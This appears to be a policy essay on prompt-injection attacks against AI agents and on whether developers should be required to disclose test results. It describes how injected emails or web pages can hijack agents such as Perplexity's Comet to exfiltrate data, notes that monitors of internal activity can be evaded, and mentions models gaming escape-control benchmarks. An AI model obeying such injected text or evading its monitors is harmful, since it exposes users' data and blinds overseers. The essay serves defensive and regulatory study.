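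The classifiers' failure rate fell by about a seventh in those three years, from 34.12% to 29.31%. The rate of successful coding injections fell by four fifths between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. On these numbers, the precedent looks too pessimistic for language models.

But the numbers measure different things. The classifier test measures whether an attack can beat the model on a given picture, while an injection rate is an average over attempts, most of them poor. If Dziemian and colleagues' results are scored the way classifiers are, with a model credited for a scenario only if nobody ever broke it, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 65%, about where classifiers stood in 2020, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores zero. The attackers in that study were also people typing text, who are weaker opponents than a program that can compute gradients. Language model developers have made successful attacks much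 rarer, which is valuable but easier than making them impossible.

The original warning was about images, and it has held up better for them than for text. Schaeffer and colleagues found that safety training did not slow white-box image attacks on open models at all. Falling success rates for written injections are not evidence that it now does.

### Defences outside the model

Computer security has dealt with a similar problem. Databases used to receive commands and users' text in one string, so a visitor to a website could type a command into the box for their name. Engineers solved this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the text could never run as a command. The solution did not depend on training a system to detect suspicious names.

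A language model has no built-in separation between its owner's instructions and other text, because everything arrives in one context. Designers can still build that separation around it. In one design for an email assistant, a planning model receives only the owner's request and fixes the steps in advance: fetch the new messages, summarise them, show the summary. A reading model then handles the messages, but it has no tools, and the surrounding software treats its output as plain text. If a stranger's email says to forward the mailbox, nothing is forwarded, because no step in the plan sends mail, even if the reading model is completely fooled.

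A simpler approach, which doesn't require improving the model, is to limit permissions. An agent that summarises mail doesn't need to send it, and taking away that ability removes one of the three conditions for automatic theft.

Both approaches have limits. A fixed plan works for "summarise my new email" but not for "deal with whatever needs doing in my inbox", where the right steps depend on what is in the messages. Separation doesn't guarantee accurate content, because an attack can still make the reading model leave the contract deadline out of the summary.

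Limiting an agent's permissions leaves a related gap. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions close to the agent's ordinary work. An assistant that sorts email needs permission to mark messages as read, so limits on its permissions would stop it from mailing out the owner's data but not from hiding the deadline by marking the message as read. The owner could approve every such change, but would then be doing much of the sorting personally.

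Dziemian and colleagues nonetheless recommend defences of this kind, arguing that the same attacks work across many models and that training alone will not be enough. Their competition did not test any such defences, so its results cannot be used to estimate how much they would help. They also warn that adaptive attacks have easily beaten defences whose designers had reported an attack success rate of 0%. That is a reason to prefer designs that make a particular action impossible over filters that try to recognise an attack.

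Another option is to monitor the model while it works. Dziemian and colleagues leave open whether monitors that read a model's reasoning or its internal activity could catch attacks that don't show in its final answer. Bailey's later work found that attackers can also evade monitors of internal activity.

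## The case for making developers disclose more

Since training leaves some attacks working, anyone who buys or regulates an AI product needs to know how well that product resists them. In a 2023 post about image hijacks on a forum for AI safety researchers, Bailey and his co-authors said they wanted AI companies to compete on robustness, which researchers can already measure. They suggested that outside auditors test for image hijacks as part of a certification system, both at the companies that train models and at those that build apps on top. They also pointed to proposals to make companies liable for harm their AI causes, and thought image hijacks might matter in such cases.

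None of this is a disclosure rule, but all of it depends on information that developers mostly hold. Customers can't reward the more robust product if they can't compare test results, and a court would struggle to judge whether a developer had been careful without knowing what the developer had tested.

### What developers publish about their agents

For the first AI Agent Index, Casper and colleagues looked for 33 kinds of information about each of 67 systems. They found a public safety policy for 13 systems (19.4%), internal safety evaluations for five (7.5%) and external ones for six (9%). The developers were more open about other things, with public documentation for 70.1% of the systems and public code for 49.3%.

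Staufer and colleagues released the second Index in February 2026, with 45 fields for each of 30 agents, or 1,350 in all. They found no information for 227 fields. Of the 240 safety fields, 135 (56%) were empty, compared with 8% of the rest. Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information on third-party testing for 23. Seven agents had documented defences against prompt injection.

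Developers varied a great deal in how much they disclosed. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one field each. Agents for businesses had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty.

The overall figure may make developers look slightly worse than they are. One of the eight safety fields is a record of known incidents, according to the University of Cambridge's press release about the Index, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Staufer and colleagues found incidents or reported security concerns for only eight agents. If the incident field counts as empty for the other 22, some of the gaps exist because nothing is known to have gone wrong. But if that field is left out, about 54% of the rest would still be empty.

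The two Indexes can't show whether disclosure is improving, because their samples are too different. Five of the 67 systems in the first had published internal safety evaluations, compared with at most five of the 30 in the second. The share may have more than doubled, but the first sample included 18 academic projects and many specialised tools, while the second concentrated on widely used products, mostly from large companies. The second was still the latest edition on the Index's website in June 2026.

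### Perplexity Comet

Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has a built-in agent that browses and acts by itself after the user types a request. Staufer and colleagues placed it in the top two of their five levels of autonomy and found that users cannot easily intervene until it finishes. Comet reads pages written by strangers and can connect to the user's other services and take actions, so it meets all three conditions for automatic data theft.

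In 2025, security researchers reported that malicious text on a web page could make Perplexity's Comet carry out commands. Others found that an attacker could use a web address to extract data from connected services. Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself, no third-party testing and no documented sandbox (a sealed-off environment that limits the damage an agent can do). OpenAI, by contrast, published a system card for ChatGPT Agent, runs the agent on a separate virtual computer and requires the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout.

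Someone choosing between the two agents could therefore learn a fair amount about the risks of one and very little about those of the other. But they could not conclude that Comet is less secure, because the eight agents with reported incidents or concerns also include ChatGPT and Claude Code, which is the best documented. Researchers probably look hardest at popular products, so the number of known incidents is a poor guide to which agent is safest.

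Staufer argued in the press release that without proper disclosure, vulnerabilities "may only come to light when they are exploited". The Comet case supports this only partly, because outside researchers found the flaws without a published evaluation. However, customers could not know whether Perplexity had tested for such flaws before release.

Other agents have had similar problems. The security project OWASP listed plausible threats to agents in its 2025 report, and its 2026 edition cites recorded vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breaches for nearly every category of risk, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). In one of these incidents, in March 2026, a version of LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models, contained a backdoor for three hours, during which people downloaded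 it nearly 47,000 times. The incident did not depend on a weakness in any language model, so even a very thorough report on the underlying model would not have covered it.

### The argument for required disclosure

The argument has four premises:

1. Some models and agents are much more robust than others.
2. Users cannot observe the difference.
3. An agent's risk depends on its tools and permissions as well as its model.
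4. Voluntary reporting has left large gaps.

If all four are true, governments have a reason to require structured reports. Staufer and colleagues write that "structured requirements may be needed".

Attack success rates in the 2026 competition ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, which is good evidence that robustness varies between models. Because it varies, published test results could help customers choose a product. Customers are unlikely to discover the difference through ordinary use. Most could not write such attacks, and even someone who made 20 independent attempts on the weakest model, each as good as the competition's average, would have about a 17% chance of seeing none succeed.

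A large company can hire its own testers, and independent researchers can rank models without waiting for developers to publish anything. Casper and colleagues suggested that governance bodies and academic labs coordinate such testing. Outside testing is an alternative to disclosure for comparing models, but it works less well for finished products. The competition's results, for example, don't show how a product performs with its vendor's extra filters on. The product's developer is in a much better position to find out.

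Results for the model alone aren't enough, because an injection that only spoils a summary in one email assistant could expose the contents of the mailbox in another that runs on the same model but can send mail. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure regulators and buyers. Practitioners interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted an "agent card" for each agent. It would list the tools and services the agent works with, its level of autonomy, and evidence that it has only the permissions its job requires ("least privilege").

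Deciding who should publish all this is harder. HubSpot, a business software company, lets customers configure their own agents, which run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and its customers can't inspect the model, so no single company could give one attack success rate that holds for every agent built this way. But OpenAI could report on the model, HubSpot could test its default settings, and each customer could record which permissions it had added. HubSpot had a security firm run penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system, but didn't publish the methods or results. It could publish both without knowing what each customer had built.

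#### Do the gaps matter?

Both Indexes rely on public documents and correspondence with developers, and neither team tested any agents. Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" when they found no public information, and used a separate label when they could confirm that something did not exist. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. Some developers may have tested their agents thoroughly and kept the results private, or shown them to business customers under confidentiality agreements.

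This is a strong reply to anyone who uses the Indexes to argue that most agents are untested or unsafe, but it does little to weaken the case for disclosure, because the public can't use results that developers keep private.

Newer evidence suggests that developers do more than the Indexes could show, though still not enough. The Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme backed by the G7, now includes questions specifically about agents. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) examined reports from 31 organisations, 26 of which build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 described specific ways of identifying risks from agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data the agent can reach. These organisations had volunteered to report, so they are probably more careful than average. One of them, a tiny company, checks what each AI tool could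 do without human action, which suggests that at least this part of an assessment need not be expensive. Running hundreds of skilled attacks would cost much more, and requiring this of every small developer would be hard to justify.

Voluntary reports are also hard to compare. Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) concluded that the Hiroshima scheme's flexibility attracts a wide range of participants but makes their reports harder to compare. A disclosure rule could require developers to state, for each injection success rate, the number of attempts, the setting, the safeguards in place, and whether the tested agent had the same tools and permissions as the product on sale.

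Developers could game even a standard disclosure format. Casper and colleagues did not score developers, partly because they worried that an index would lead to superficial, selective disclosures. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra raises a related problem with tests of whether AI systems might escape human control. She writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the benchmarks, and argues that talk of auditing is premature while companies make few structured claims that an auditor could check. Her concern applies less to prompt injection, where an auditor can at least check whether an agent sent the email. But a developer could still train on a published set of attacks and report an impressive score, so auditors would need fresh attacks.

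#### Would disclosure help attackers?

A detailed report could help attackers as well as customers. A working attack is the most dangerous thing to publish, and customers don't need it. Developers can publish success rates and test conditions and share the attacks privately with those who can fix the weakness, much as the competition's organisers shared their data. Allison-Hope and Wallace, who are connected with the nonprofit Partnership on AI, recommend in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026) that developers decide who a disclosure is for, and what decisions it should inform, before deciding what to publish.

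The law can allow for this too. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, lets developers redact reports to protect cybersecurity or trade secrets. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they must generally describe and justify what they remove, and they must keep the full version for five years.

Disclosure still carries some risk, because attackers can use a published success rate to choose which product to try first and a list of permissions to see what they could gain. But they can often discover both by using the product, while customers rarely have the skill or time to do so. Secrecy therefore tends to hurt customers more than attackers.

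#### What disclosure cannot do

A developer can publish a bad result and leave the flaw in place. The advocacy group ARI makes this complaint about California's law, calling "mere transparency" insufficient in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (ARI, 2025). Disclosure improves security only if someone acts on it, for example if customers switch products or a regulator sets a minimum standard. The proposals from 2023 would give developers reasons to fix flaws, which disclosure alone may not.

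Governments could skip disclosure and require safer designs, for example by banning agents from sending private data without approval. That would protect people sooner in the cases it covered, but the right restriction depends on the agent's job, and a regulator without test results would have trouble choosing one. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can keep up. That is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but a weak argument against adding restrictions if the test results are bad.

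### What the law requires in late 2026

SB 53 requires some developers to publish test results, but only for a narrow set of risks. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Before releasing such a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

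A prompt injection could in principle contribute to such an incident, perhaps by making an agent take part in an enormous cyberattack, but the theft of one person's mailbox falls far below the threshold. The law does not mention prompt injection or require a separate report for each agent. A company that only builds agents on other developers' models has no reporting duties under it. Even a company with reporting duties could comply without publishing an injection success rate for its browser agent. The penalties are also modest. Amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

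New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, as AEI reports. Like California's, they focus on the most powerful models.

Since July 2025, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models has had chapters on transparency and on safety and security, both cited in *Evaluation Cards* (2026). The code is for companies that provide models, so it does not fill the gap for those that only build agents on them. California's SB 53 requires public disclosures, while similar disclosures under the EU's AI Act go to regulators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Regulators could use the EU disclosures to demand improvements, but customers could not use them to compare two agents.

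The United States has no equivalent federal law yet. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would set requirements for model cards, independent audits and incident reports based on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By early December, Congress had a revised version and two stronger proposals to consider. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

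The bills are mainly about models, although a new regulator could choose to test them inside the agents that people use. The White House has likewise given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. In 2023, Bailey and his co-authors wanted auditors to examine both the companies that train the most powerful models and those that only build products on them. The companies that train the models will probably face audits well before the others.
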